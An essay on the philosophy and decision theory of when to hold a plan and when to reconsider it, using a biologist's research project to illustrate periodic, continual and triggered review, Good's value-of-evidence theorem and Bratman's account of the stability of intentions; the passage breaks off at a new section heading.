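# Re-evaluating Goals at Intervals or Continually: When to Hold a Plan and When to Reconsider It

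## What it means to reconsider a plan, and when one can do it

Anyone who pursues a goal over several years has to decide how often to ask whether it is still the right one. This question belongs to the philosophy of action and to decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. A person may never finish anything if she asks every day, and may spend a decade on a mistake if she never does. Most people do something in between. They reconsider on certain dates or when something happens, or they try to keep going through periods when the plan no longer looks good. The hard cases are those in which a person's judgement has changed even though she has learned nothing new.

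Suppose a biologist is in the first year of a five-year project to find out how a soil bacterium survives drying out. She plans to disable its genes one at a time and see which mutants die when dried. A colleague has offered her a place on a safer project that will almost certainly yield a modest paper. Every week she wonders whether to drop her own project and accept.

Her goal is the outcome she has settled on pursuing, which is to know how the bacterium survives. Her plan is the course of action she has chosen to reach it, and it is only partly filled in. She knows she will spend the first year building mutants and running a pilot screen, but she doesn't know which genes she will follow up in year four, and it would be silly to decide that now. In *Rational Planning Agency*, the philosopher Bratman (2017) describes how partial plans like this settle questions about the future, pose problems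 of means (she needs a drying chamber), filter the solutions (a chamber that is free only in year three is no use) and guide action.

She can give up the plan and keep the goal. If disabling genes gets her nowhere, she could compare the proteins in dry and wet cells instead. Accepting the colleague's offer would mean giving up the goal too. Working scientists seem to expect to change their plans often while keeping the same goal. In advice that Stanford University (2024) published, Fischbach, who teaches researchers there how to choose and plan their problems, calls it "an illusion" that the original plan will unfold exactly. He says people who plan are really choosing an ensemble of paths, and when something knocks them off one they can usually move to another.

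What she does on Sunday evenings could also be either monitoring or reconsideration. Monitoring means checking how the present plan is going without comparing it with the alternatives. For example, she counts the mutants, plots their survival, notices that the incubator runs two degrees hot and repairs it. Reconsideration means comparing the alternatives again to decide whether to keep the plan or the goal. It is mostly about the colleague's offer, which plays no part in monitoring. She may make the whole comparison and still change nothing. Monitoring may give her a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't commit her to doing so.

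### One bad month on three schedules

Suppose that in the first week of March a faulty incubator kills her cultures. In each of the next three weeks, a test run fails. All the bacteria come out of the drying chamber dead, including the unmodified ones that should survive, and she doesn't know why. Her response depends on when she allows herself to reconsider.

Under **continual reconsideration**, she chooses afresh at every step whatever now looks best. Each Monday she compares her project with the safer one, using everything she believes that morning. After the incubator fault, she stays with her project. After two unexplained failures, the choice is close. After the third, the safer project looks better, and she writes to her colleague to accept. If she discovers in April that somebody had set the chamber wrongly, her original project may look better again, but by then she may not be able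 to return to it. She can also choose afresh without changing course, as she would in a good month, when she would make the same four comparisons and stay with her project after each.

Under **periodic review**, she reconsiders the plan on dates fixed in advance, such as the end of June and the end of December, and keeps to it in between. In March she repairs the incubator, tests the chamber and records the failures, but doesn't consider the colleague's offer. She compares the offer with her plan in June, when she also has the results from April and May.

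Under **triggered review**, she reconsiders when a stated event occurs or a threshold is reached, whatever the date. Her rule might be to reopen the question after three unexplained failures in a row, or as soon as another laboratory publishes the answer. The first week's failure doesn't count, because she knows what went wrong. The next three do, so she makes one comparison, at the end of the month. If the third of those runs had worked, she would have made no comparison in March. This schedule depends more on monitoring than the others do, because somebody has to count the failures.

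She can combine these by setting a fixed date in June and a trigger for emergencies before then. Advice about taking stock often leaves the schedule open. Fischbach's rule of thumb is 90% doing and 10% switching to a different mode and updating the approach. Over five years, that 10% is six months, which she could take as half a day every week or five weeks every year. If March went badly, the weekly schedule would let her reconsider the plan within days, while she might have to wait months for the yearly block.

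Economists were the first to study when people reconsider their plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan later will follow it, even if his expectations about his future wants and means all prove correct. He believed that nobody had analysed the problem before. In his example, a consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. If the consumer re-evaluates periodically, he follows his first plan until the first review, then chooses the best plan for what is left and follows that until the next review, so his actual consumption combines parts of different plans. If he re-evaluates continuously, he follows each plan only for the instant in which he makes it. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) established the question in philosophy. It treats intentions as elements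 of partial plans and has a chapter on when it is rational to reconsider them. AI planning researchers took up the question around 1990, when they tried to build programs that could act in a changing world. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a paper from the early 1990s that went online only in 2013, describe the designer's task as balancing how often an agent reassesses its options against its commitment to plans it has already chosen.

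### Trees, expected value and the two stages

A decision tree is the usual way to represent a sequence of choices. In Rao and Georgeff's account, a tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks an act, chance nodes, which represent uncertainty in the world, and terminal nodes, which carry the value of an outcome. Their example is a politician called Phil, who is sure of keeping his seat in the House of Representatives and could run for the Senate instead. He values a House seat at 200, a Senate seat at 300 and a lost Senate race at 100. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Phil's chance of winning the Senate race is *p*, running for it has an expected value of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 200 whenever *p* is above one half. He can also commission an opinion poll before he decides, but in a calculation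 like this the poll helps him only if some result could move *p* from one side of one half to the other.

Phil could also retire. He knows this but doesn't take it seriously, and Rao and Georgeff leave it out of the goals he deliberates over. Any real person who draws a tree prunes some branches like this, and reconsidering a plan can include putting one back.

Sometimes a decision tree shows which option is better without any arithmetic. *Academic coaching and decision analysis* applies one to a researcher choosing between a professorship and a career as a software developer. For this researcher, the professorship is more likely to work out, pays more, and is at least as good for free time and autonomy, so there is nothing to weigh. The biologist does have to weigh her options, because her own project is better if it succeeds but more likely to fail.

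Here is her tree with invented numbers. Solving the problem is worth 100 to her and failing is worth 0. The safer project is worth 40 if she joins now and 30 if she joins at the end of the first year. Her pilot screen, due at the end of that year, has an even chance of working. If it works, her chance of solving the problem is 0.8, and if it doesn't, 0.1. She has four plans, leaving out the perverse one of staying only if the screen fails.

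| Plan | Value if the screen works | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the safer project now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Go on, and stay whatever happens | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Go on, stay if the screen works, switch if it fails | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Go on, then switch whatever happens | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The planning stage is before she has done anything, when she chooses a whole row of this table. The action stages are the later moments when she takes single steps. The one that matters here is the end of the first year, when she has the result of the screen. A plan is time consistent if she judges it best at the planning stage and still judges it best at each action stage. The third row is time consistent. If the screen works, staying is worth 80 and switching is worth 30, so she would stay. If it fails, switching is worth 30 and staying is worth 10, so she would switch. In both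 cases she would make the choice she planned a year before.

So leaving after a failed screen follows the plan, which already included that step. Time consistency fails when an event she foresaw happens as she expected, but she now ranks the options differently than she did when she made the plan. Time consistency doesn't cover events she left out of the tree. If a new technique appears in the autumn that could do five years of her work in six months, she has no earlier judgement about what to do, so she has to redraw the tree.

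All this also assumes that the biologist remembers what she has done. The game theorist Harold Kuhn introduced the notion of perfect recall in 1953. An agent with perfect recall remembers at every decision what it did and what it knew at its earlier ones. This is weaker than having perfect information, since the biologist can remember every step she took and still have no idea which gene matters. An agent with imperfect recall forgets something it did or knew earlier in the same problem, which makes some plans impossible to carry out. If the biologist loses her notebook and can't tell whether Tuesday's failure was the second or the third, she can no longer follow her rule about three failures in a row, even though the rule is still sensible.

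### What to do about one's own later choices

The table treats every row as something she could simply do. That is doubtful if she knows she will judge differently when the time comes, and the literature has three standard ways of handling the doubt. The usual example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the sirens. He can order the crew to tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained and later choose between sailing home and staying on the island for good. He would most like to sail past unrestrained and continue home, but he knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

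A **naive** chooser ignores the possibility that she will later depart from her plan. She treats every path through the decision tree as open and sets off on the best one. Naive Ulysses doesn't order the crew to tie him up, expects to sail home, and ends up on the island. A **sophisticated** chooser predicts what she will want at each later point, rules out the paths she won't follow, and takes the best of those that remain. Sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him up. A **resolute** chooser carries out the plan she chose at the start, even though she would now choose a different act if she were deciding afresh.

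The biologist also faces a temptation she can foresee. She knows from earlier projects that she is exhausted at the end of every year, and that anything easier then looks very attractive. Suppose she can foresee that, for a few weeks, the safer project will look better to her than her own even if the screen has worked. This is a judgement shift, a temporary and foreseeable change in what seems best. If she is naive, she goes on now because she believes her plan is worth 55, switches in December whatever the screen shows, and gets 30. If she is sophisticated, she sees that going on would lead to the 30 in the bottom row, compares it with the 40 from joining the safer project today, and joins today. If she is resolute, she goes on, stays through the December slump if the screen has worked, and gets the 55.

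She could also bind herself in advance by turning her colleague down now in terms that rule out asking again. That gives her the second row, worth 45, which is better than 40. It is 10 short of the best plan because the refusal keeps her from switching when she is tired, as intended, but also when the screen has failed and she should switch.

These figures don't show that resolute choice is correct. They all use the values she had at the planning stage, and it is disputed whether those values should take priority over the ones she has in December. It is also disputed what resolute choice could be. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that rational agents are sophisticated, and questions whether it makes sense to speak of choosing against one's own preferences at the time. On this view, if she cares about honouring earlier commitments, that should already figure in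 how she values the outcomes. The entry also doesn't count Ulysses as a case for resolution, because the song changes what he wants. The defenders of resolute choice it refers to are mostly concerned with people whose attitudes to risk break the independence axiom, which says roughly that an outcome shared by two options should not affect which of them one prefers. Such people can depart from their own plans even without an influence like the song or fatigue.

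Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, favours a fourth policy, which he calls wise choice. Unlike the sophisticated chooser, the wise chooser accepts that what is rational at a later stage may depend on what she did earlier or might have done.

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* provides some experimental evidence on how people actually behave. The experiment recorded both how subjects evaluated decision problems and what they decided. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

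## The case for reconsidering at every step

There is a good argument for the biologist's habit of comparing her project with the safer one every Monday. If her own project still looks better, she continues and loses nothing, and if the other one does, she switches and avoids another week on the worse option. So, provided the comparison takes no time or effort, she should expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't make it. On this view, her only reason to keep to a plan should be that it still seems the best option today, not that she adopted it last year.

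### Why free evidence can't hurt on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved part of this in a 1967 note. His theorem concerns someone who has to choose among several acts and can first make an observation without giving anything up. She maximises expected value and updates by conditionalization, which means that her new probability for any hypothesis after an observation is her old probability for it given that observation. Good proved that her expected value from observing and then choosing is never lower than from choosing at once, and that it is higher if what she might observe could change her choice.

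In a version of the example with simpler numbers, the biologist's present project is certain to be worth 10. An alternative is worth 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, which makes 8 on average, so without further evidence she stays and gets 10. Now a well-informed friend offers to predict, for free, whether the alternative will succeed. The friend is right 80% of the time, both when it will succeed and when it will fail.

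She will hear "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After a yes, the chance that the alternative succeeds is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so it is worth about 14.5 and she switches. After a no, the chance is 0.08/0.56, or one in seven, so it is worth less than 3 and she stays. The table multiplies the probability of each answer by the value of each act after that answer.

| | Friend says yes | Friend says no | Total |
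|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4.4 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Switch | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Do whichever is better after each answer | 6.4 | 5.6 | 12 |

Someone who chooses without listening has to pick one of the first two rows and take its total, but someone who listens can pick the larger number in each column, so her total is at least as large as either row's.

This is already Good's proof, apart from the notation. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the entry for act *j* and result *k*. It is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of the probability of the hypothesis, times the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, times the value of the act if it is true. The theorem then says that

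Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. Torsell (2024) goes through the steps in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and traces the idea back well before Good, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician L. J. Savage.

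The value of the friend's opinion depends on how accurate it is. At 80% accuracy, it adds 2. An infallible friend would add 4, which is the most that any evidence about this alternative could be worth to her. A friend who was right 60% of the time would add nothing, because even after a yes the alternative would be worth 10, the same as staying.

If the 80% tip costs 3, listening is a mistake, because she pays 3 for something worth 2 and is left with an expected 9 instead of 10. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that "free" has to exclude costs of money, time and opportunity, including "constant dithering". Looking must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it.

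The theorem is also only about expected value. Even with the free tip, there is a 12% chance that the friend wrongly says yes and she gives up a sure 10 for nothing, but that doesn't show she was wrong to listen.

### Mondays when nothing has happened

The argument so far supports looking at new evidence. On many Mondays the biologist has none, and it is less obvious what she gains by going over the old evidence again.

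Good faced a version of this problem. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on all the evidence she already has to one based on part of it, and a theorem about gathering more evidence doesn't seem to answer him. As Torsell recounts, Good replied that one can treat the evidence one already has as a kind of record, and that consulting the record is an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, the theorem applies. By this reasoning, the biologist can gain from rereading her notebook in a week when nothing has happened in the laboratory, since she won't have had all of it in mind when she last reconsidered.

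Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the result to uncertain information, such as a faint band on a gel that makes a hypothesis more likely without settling whether it is true. Skyrms then showed that the result holds whether the change in belief comes from an experiment or from an hour of thinking with no new outside input.

Skyrms does require that she trust the change in advance. Suppose someone asks her on Sunday how likely her project is to fail, given that tomorrow's thinking leaves her 70% confident that it will. If she answers 70%, she regards tomorrow's thinking as a way of learning, and the theorem covers it. The theorem doesn't cover it if she answers 40% because she is always gloomy on Mondays.

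This result substantially supports the continual view, because it means that reconsidering without new information can be worthwhile for the same reason an experiment can, as long as the person expects her judgement to improve or at least not get worse.

### Choosing afresh leads back to the best plan

One might still think that the Monday chooser loses something by never committing to a whole plan. A good plan coordinates steps that are years apart, and she only ever chooses the next one.

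The mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, from the 1950s, answers this worry. Whatever the first steps of a best plan are, the rest of the plan must be the best way to go on from wherever those steps lead. If there were a better way to go on from some point the plan might reach, substituting it would improve the whole plan, so the original wouldn't have been the best.

The principle also gives a method for choosing, working back from the end. The value of a position is the value of the best act available there, and the value of an act is the average value of the positions it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In the biologist's five-year project, the position at the end of the first year is worth 80 if her pilot screen has worked and she stays, and 30 if it has failed and she switches. Going on now is worth the average, 55, which is more than the 40 from joining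 the safer project today. So she goes on, and at the end of the year she compares her options again and takes the better one.

That is the third row of the earlier table, the best of her four plans, and she has followed it without binding herself to it. If she had sworn to keep the plan, she would have done the same things in the same circumstances. The naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers would all agree with her here too, because she has no later change of preference to ignore, predict or resist.

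Choosing afresh in this sense takes foresight, because on the first day she has to correctly predict what she will do in a year's time. She can do that if her preferences are stable and she will remember what she has done and learned. Under those conditions a binding plan adds nothing and may do harm, as when refusing the colleague's offer for good left her with 45 instead of 55. It may also keep her from using a new technique she hadn't thought of, which is a harm no table shows.

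### Money already spent and decisions already made

Suppose that by the end of the first year she has spent £40,000 and most of her weekends on the project, and the screen has failed. Staying is now worth 10 and switching is worth 30. The money and the weekends are gone whichever she chooses, so they are not a reason to stay, even if switching seems to waste them.

But they are also gone if she stays. Economists call a cost that no available choice can recover a sunk cost. If its size is *c*, the comparison is between 10 − *c* and 30 − *c*, and switching is better by 20 whatever *c* is. Many people seem to let such costs sway them, even though the costs don't affect which option is better.

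It is easy to take this argument too far. What she bought with the money can still matter, because a freezer full of mutants may make the next experiment cheaper, and she might be able to sell the drying chamber. The remaining work matters too. If the project needed only one more month, she might well be right to finish it, but the reason would be that a month is a short time, which would be equally true if someone else had paid for the previous four years.

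She has also made a decision, but some philosophers deny on general grounds that this binds her in a way that money doesn't. They distinguish synchronic requirements of rationality, which govern a person's attitudes at one time, from diachronic ones, which govern how those attitudes fit together across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines time-slice rationality as the view that no fundamental requirements are diachronic. Brian Hedden defends this view in *Time-slice rationality* (2015) and proposes replacing conditionalization with a rule that one's beliefs should fit one's current evidence. Podgorski (2016), who opposes the view, lists Sarah Moss as sympathetic to it and quotes Hedden's informal statement that, when we evaluate rationality, a person's relation to her earlier self isn't importantly different from her relation to somebody else.

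If we apply this to plans, the biologist's decision last year is rather like advice from a colleague. If a colleague had told her to stay on the project, she would want to know why, and she might defer if he knew more than she did. But she wouldn't think she had to stay because he had once made up his mind. In the same way, she can treat her old decision as evidence that there were good reasons for the project. That evidence may be useful if she has forgotten the reasons, but it adds nothing if she remembers them all.

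Podgorski objects to going this far, arguing for diachronic norms that apply to mental processes such as reasoning, which take time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one such norm, that one ought to fill in the details of one's partial plans. If the biologist intends to follow up some genes in year four, she ought to settle at some point which ones. A defender of time-slices could reply that she ought to settle this because she still wants the result, and that if she no longer wanted it, there would be nothing to fill in. The paper also explores a synchronic treatment of its own example.

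A narrower claim is enough to support the continual view, and Tenenbaum defends one in *Minimalism about Intention*. He argues that intentions for the future that aren't yet guiding any action create no rational requirements of their own. Any requirements that seem to come from them come from the person's judgements about what is worth doing, or from actions already under way.

In Tenenbaum's example, someone wants to take a holiday in December, finds several destinations equally good and settles on Paris. A few days later he buys a nonrefundable ticket, which gives him an ordinary reason to go to Paris, since London would now cost him more. Before he buys it, he has only the intention. If he drops the intention then and goes to London instead, he gets a holiday that he rightly judged to be just as good, and Tenenbaum can't find anything irrational in that. Deciding early is still useful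 because intentions usually last until one acts on them, even if it isn't irrational to drop one.

The harder case for Tenenbaum is Larry, who is choosing between life as a professional footballer and life as a stay-at-home father. Neither is better, but they aren't equal either, since adding $200 to one wouldn't make it better than the other. Larry decides on football, spends $200 on a ball and net, and the next day changes his mind for no reason. This looks foolish. In Tenenbaum's variation, Larry mishears a phone call and justifiably believes that his team has dropped him. He gives up the intention, as he should, and when he learns of the mistake he decides to stay at home. This seems just as odd, even though Larry hasn't broken any rule against abandoning intentions. Tenenbaum thinks we call Larry irrational because we imagine him repeatedly changing his mind, losing $200 each time, until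 he is poor. That would be irrational, but only because he needs money for nearly everything else he wants. It doesn't follow that any single change of mind was wrong, just as someone who shouldn't accept every drink at a party needn't refuse any particular one.

I find it hard to see how a rule about the whole series helps Larry on any particular morning.

If a person who chooses afresh at every step looks only at the choice in front of him, each switch is permissible, including the one that ruins him. He also has to take into account the switches he has already made and anticipate later ones.

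Tenenbaum's conclusion is also more limited than the continual view. He rejects a rule against dropping an intention without reconsidering it, and a rule that reconsidering an intention does not by itself justify dropping it. He does not refute the idea that people should be disposed not to reconsider in the first place, which he leaves for separate treatment. The best case for that idea appeals to human limits and to other ends such as coordination, and he only sketches his doubts about it.

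### What the argument assumes

Reconsidering at every step makes sense only if thinking takes little or no time, money or effort. The example of the tip that cost 3 shows what happens otherwise, and the same calculation applies to an afternoon spent comparing projects. What each review takes also affects how far apart reviews should be.

The biologist's judgement has to be sound at the time of the review. Skyrms notes that Good's proof assumes she will update correctly and then choose the best act, and that she is certain she will. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither has any reason to want the evidence. Bellman's principle also requires that she want the same things at the review as she did when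 she planned.

She must remember everything relevant, because working back from the end gives the right answer only if she knows which position she is in at each point.

She also has to read the evidence correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos in which Good's theorem fails for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson into a stranger counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. If she glances at it, she can place the hand only to within one step either side. Before or after looking, she can bet that the number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If she doesn't look, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at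 53, she can narrow it down to 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so she would do better not to look. It is disputed whether this can really happen, because it requires her not to know exactly what her own evidence is. If she knew that it left only 52, 53 and 54 open, she could work out that the hand was at 53.

Finally, the case for reconsidering at every step holds only if nobody else is relying on the plan. The tables show only what the biologist's choices are worth to her, given what she does later. They don't include, for example, the effect on a technician who has turned down another job because she told him she would need him in year three.

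## The case for habits of not reconsidering

If the biologist compares projects every Monday, her technician can't count on her, and she loses part of the day each time. Bratman bases his case for stable plans on these two problems.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding each question when it arises. First, deliberation takes time, so a person who leaves every question until the moment of action will have to answer many of them in a hurry. Second, she needs to settle some things early to coordinate with other people and with herself at other times.

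### How a partial plan narrows the question

Bratman gives an example in which he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and hasn't worked out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limo, but he plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules the limo out without weighing its merits and compares only a cab and a bus. The biologist's plan rules out a drying chamber that is free only in year three in the same way. Bratman is following two requirements. His plans have to be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he has to fill in the means by the time he needs them.

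None of this saves him any effort if he keeps asking whether to fly on Sunday. Each time, he would also have to reconsider the limo and his wife's plan to meet him when he lands. So Bratman makes not reconsidering the default. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's later collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, writes that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

Some new information is clearly reason enough to reconsider a plan. If Bratman comes to believe that he can't fly on Sunday, he can't rationally go on intending to, so he must reconsider. He doesn't need to reconsider if he merely finds another reason to fly that day. He calls the difficult cases in between prima facie triggers. Suppose he has chosen a play over a piano concert. At the theatre he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money, or on the way there he hears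 about a string quartet he could go to instead.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what now seems best, which suggests that there is no reason to keep it once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes effort. If he stopped to compare the play with the quartet, he might well prefer the quartet, but he would also have to find the hall and rearrange anything he had planned around the play. If all that is more trouble than the better music is worth to him, he does better to see the play, even though he would have picked the quartet if he had been choosing from scratch. Bratman calls this a "would-change/not-worth-it" case, and he calls it a "would-change/worth-it" case if the gain outweighs the trouble.

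### Deliberation, policy and habit

A person can decide not to reconsider a plan, which is called deliberative nonreconsideration. Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, retells an example from Bratman's 1987 book about a politician in a televised debate. His opponent makes an unexpectedly effective argument on the point the politician had planned to attack. The politician asks himself whether to rethink the attack, sees that he has no time and would probably improvise badly, and goes ahead with what his team prepared.

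Not reconsidering a plan is policy-based if a person applies a general rule about when to reconsider, as when the biologist puts her colleague's offer aside in March because she compares projects only in June and December. It is nondeliberative if she neither deliberates about whether to reconsider nor applies such a rule, as when the theatregoer sees the price, pays and walks in.

Bratman thinks the nondeliberative kind is the most common, because anyone who regularly stopped to deliberate about whether to deliberate would get "hopelessly tangled up". Habit usually settles the matter, in a broad sense that includes what a person notices and what strikes her as a problem. These habits differ a great deal. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes a passage from Bratman's 1987 book that imagines one planner who reopens a plan when the world differs slightly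 from what he expected, and another who would do so only for something like an earthquake.

Livingston reports Bratman's suggestion that a sensible habit would lead someone to reconsider when there is a problem for the plan, but not when the plan merely poses a problem to solve. A lecturer who intends to give a talk next week hasn't decided whether to sit or stand. The plan poses that problem, and he can solve it without asking whether to give the talk. If he wakes up with a fever and a sore throat, he has a problem for the plan, and the habit would lead him to reconsider.

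### The two-tier test

Bratman judges a single failure to reconsider by the habit behind it, and he judges the habit by its long-run results. A habit is reasonable if its expected effect on the satisfaction of a person's rational desires is above some threshold, even if she could have a better one. If a reasonable habit leads her not to reconsider an intention, then it is reasonable of her not to. It is also reasonable to act on the intention if she had good reason to form it.

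Suppose the biologist meets fifty prima facie triggers a year, such as a discouraging result or a new paper, and that properly reconsidering her plan takes a day. Reconsidering would lead her to change the plan in four of the fifty cases, and each change would save her ten days of work. Here is how some habits would do.

| Habit | Days spent reconsidering | Days saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
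| Reconsider at every trigger | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Reconsider at the ten most striking, which include three of the four | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She has the habit in the middle row. The trigger she misses comes in April, when a supplier's newsletter mentions a price cut on a ready-made set of mutants. She ignores price changes because they hardly ever matter, and she spends the next few weeks building mutants that she could have bought. A day's thought would have saved her ten days, so her habit led to a bad outcome. But the same habit puts her 20 days ahead over the year, so on Bratman's test it was reasonable of her to ignore the newsletter.

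A habit that picked out exactly the right four triggers would gain her 36 days, but she can't expect to have one. Cariani explains why in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. His argument is about planning programs built on Bratman's theory, but it also applies to people. Checking whether to reconsider has to take less effort than reconsidering, or she might as well deliberate every time. And if such an easy check could perfectly predict which new options she would end up choosing, she wouldn't need to deliberate. So any habit worth having will sometimes be wrong. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option that conflicts with its plan is valuable enough in a single respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

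Livingston describes such cases slightly differently. On this account, the biologist was rational in building the mutants by hand, even though the act itself was irrational when judged only by the reasons for and against it at the time.

### What other people can count on

The table counts only the biologist's own working days. Bratman thinks we should also count the coordination that a habit makes possible. If I know that you rarely reconsider lunch plans, I will be more willing to make them with you and to go out of my way to turn up. Similarly, a person starting a book can more easily justify her own early sacrifices if she knows she won't treat every discouraging week as an excuse to reconsider the book.

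This can favour a more stubborn habit than the one that does best in the table. Suppose the biologist reconsiders at only five triggers a year and catches one of the four that matter. She gains 10 days and spends 5, for a net gain of 5 days, which is 15 fewer than her present habit gives her. But if the technician will stay only with someone that steady, and his help is worth 30 days a year to her, the stubborn habit is better overall.

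Makowski thinks Bratman's account favours stability too much. He points out that people in unstable surroundings often abandon parts of their plans without reconsidering them at all, a kind of case Bratman deliberately leaves aside. Makowski would add a norm of plasticity, under which plans should be flexible enough to suit the planner's environment. A defender of the two-tier test could accept much of this, since a habit of rarely reconsidering will do badly on it where conditions change quickly.

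### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences, but breaking one promise, made to a dying man on a desert island, would do more good. The rule utilitarian says to keep the promise. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", because someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences has no good reason to follow it when breaking it would do more good.

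Bratman's test seems open to the same objection. If the biologist reads the newsletter and sees at once that a day's thought would save her ten days, it would be odd for her to follow her habit, because she values it only for saving time.

Bratman answers by restricting the test. If it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth the time and effort, she has to reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement. Whether she should reconsider depends on the habit only in the other cases. The habit excuses her in April because she didn't see what the newsletter meant for her work. Bratman could have tried to include an exception for obvious cases in every reasonable habit, but he doubts that habits with the exception always have better results.

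The restriction answers Smart's objection, but it also means that Bratman's theory can't justify keeping to a plan when the planner can plainly see that she would do better to reopen it. If she should ever keep to the plan in such a case, it will be because she has reason to distrust what she sees, or because of something like resolute choice, which McClennen defends.

Bratman read McClennen as holding the unrestricted version of the test, on which a good habit governs even the obvious cases. He thought this version might suit people who design planning machines, because a designer can install whatever strategy has the best long-run results without having to persuade the machine to accept both the strategy and the reasons for it. In *Planning and the stability of intention*, DeHelian and McClennen reply that McClennen was defending a different view of planning. They claim that this view reduces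 the rule-worship problem as Bratman's restriction does, that Bratman could adopt it consistently with his analysis of plans, and that it gives no reason to hold people and machines to different standards. If they are right, Bratman's choice between a restricted and an unrestricted test leaves out a third option.

### Is stability just a side effect of being busy?

Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, explains much of the same behaviour without any special habits. Thinking takes time, so people have to consider questions in some order, and they keep an intention until they get to the question of whether to change it. Suppose the biologist has a grant report due on Thursday and a broken drying chamber. She will deal with both before she considers leaving the project, and until then she carries on, so she may look committed when she is only busy.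 Smith thinks this happens in every real reasoner, human or artificial. He also denies that people can always override their rules of reasoning by reflecting on them, so he rejects Bratman's contrast between people and machines.

Smith may well be right about much everyday stability. But on a free afternoon in May, when the biologist has nothing else to think about, scheduling gives her no reason to leave the question alone, while the technician's reliance on her still does. One can also ask whether she orders her questions sensibly, and the natural way to answer is to look at how that ordering works out over time, which is the two-tier test again.

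### Can an intention create its own reason?

If deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, denies that intending to do something gives a person any reason to do it. On his view, the intention only requires that if she intends an end and believes some means is necessary, she intends the means. She could also meet that requirement by dropping the end.

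Bratman says an intention gives an agent a "framework reason", which affects what she should do by settling which options she compares. He doesn't treat the intention as another consideration to weigh alongside her desires and beliefs. The force of a framework reason depends on how well planning in general serves her desires.

He also takes the history of an intention into account. If the politician's plan of attack was foolish from the start, he may be right not to rethink it on air, but that doesn't make the plan rational. In Livingston's reconstruction of the 1987 book, an intention that someone has kept without deliberating is rational only if it was rational to form it and has been rational not to reconsider it since.

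Mintoff, in *How can intentions make actions rational*, sets out a more permissive answer, citing the philosopher David Gauthier. On this view, keeping a commitment can be rational even when another act would now be better, provided the person expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment. Bratman's restriction rules this out when the better act is obvious and she has no reason to doubt her judgement.

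Livingston objects, more practically, that nobody knows how to assess a habit by its long-run results. Doing so would require a classification of intentions, the right degree of stability for each type, and an account of how habits interact with circumstances. Even Bratman's rough advice, to reconsider when the stakes are high and there is a good opportunity, has exceptions. Someone trying to fall asleep has a lot at stake and plenty of time to rethink her approach, but rethinking it will keep her awake. Livingston would judge each case directly, counting it as rational not to reconsider if and only if the person's reasons support not reconsidering at least as well as they support reconsidering.

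This works well for someone who reopens a plan because muddled thinking has convinced him that he can't get past some obstacle. Bratman's test might excuse him if his habits were good overall, though it probably shouldn't. It works less well for the newsletter, because the biologist hardly reasoned about it and so didn't reason badly. To decide whether she had good reason to give it a day's thought, we would have to ask how often such newsletters are worth a day's thought, and then we would be evaluating her habit.

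Bratman later became less sure of the two-tier justification, according to Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Lund University's 2016 description of his lectures lists a two-tier account as only one of several possible responses to the question of why the special stability of plans isn't "a kind of bad faith".

### Working for a fixed term

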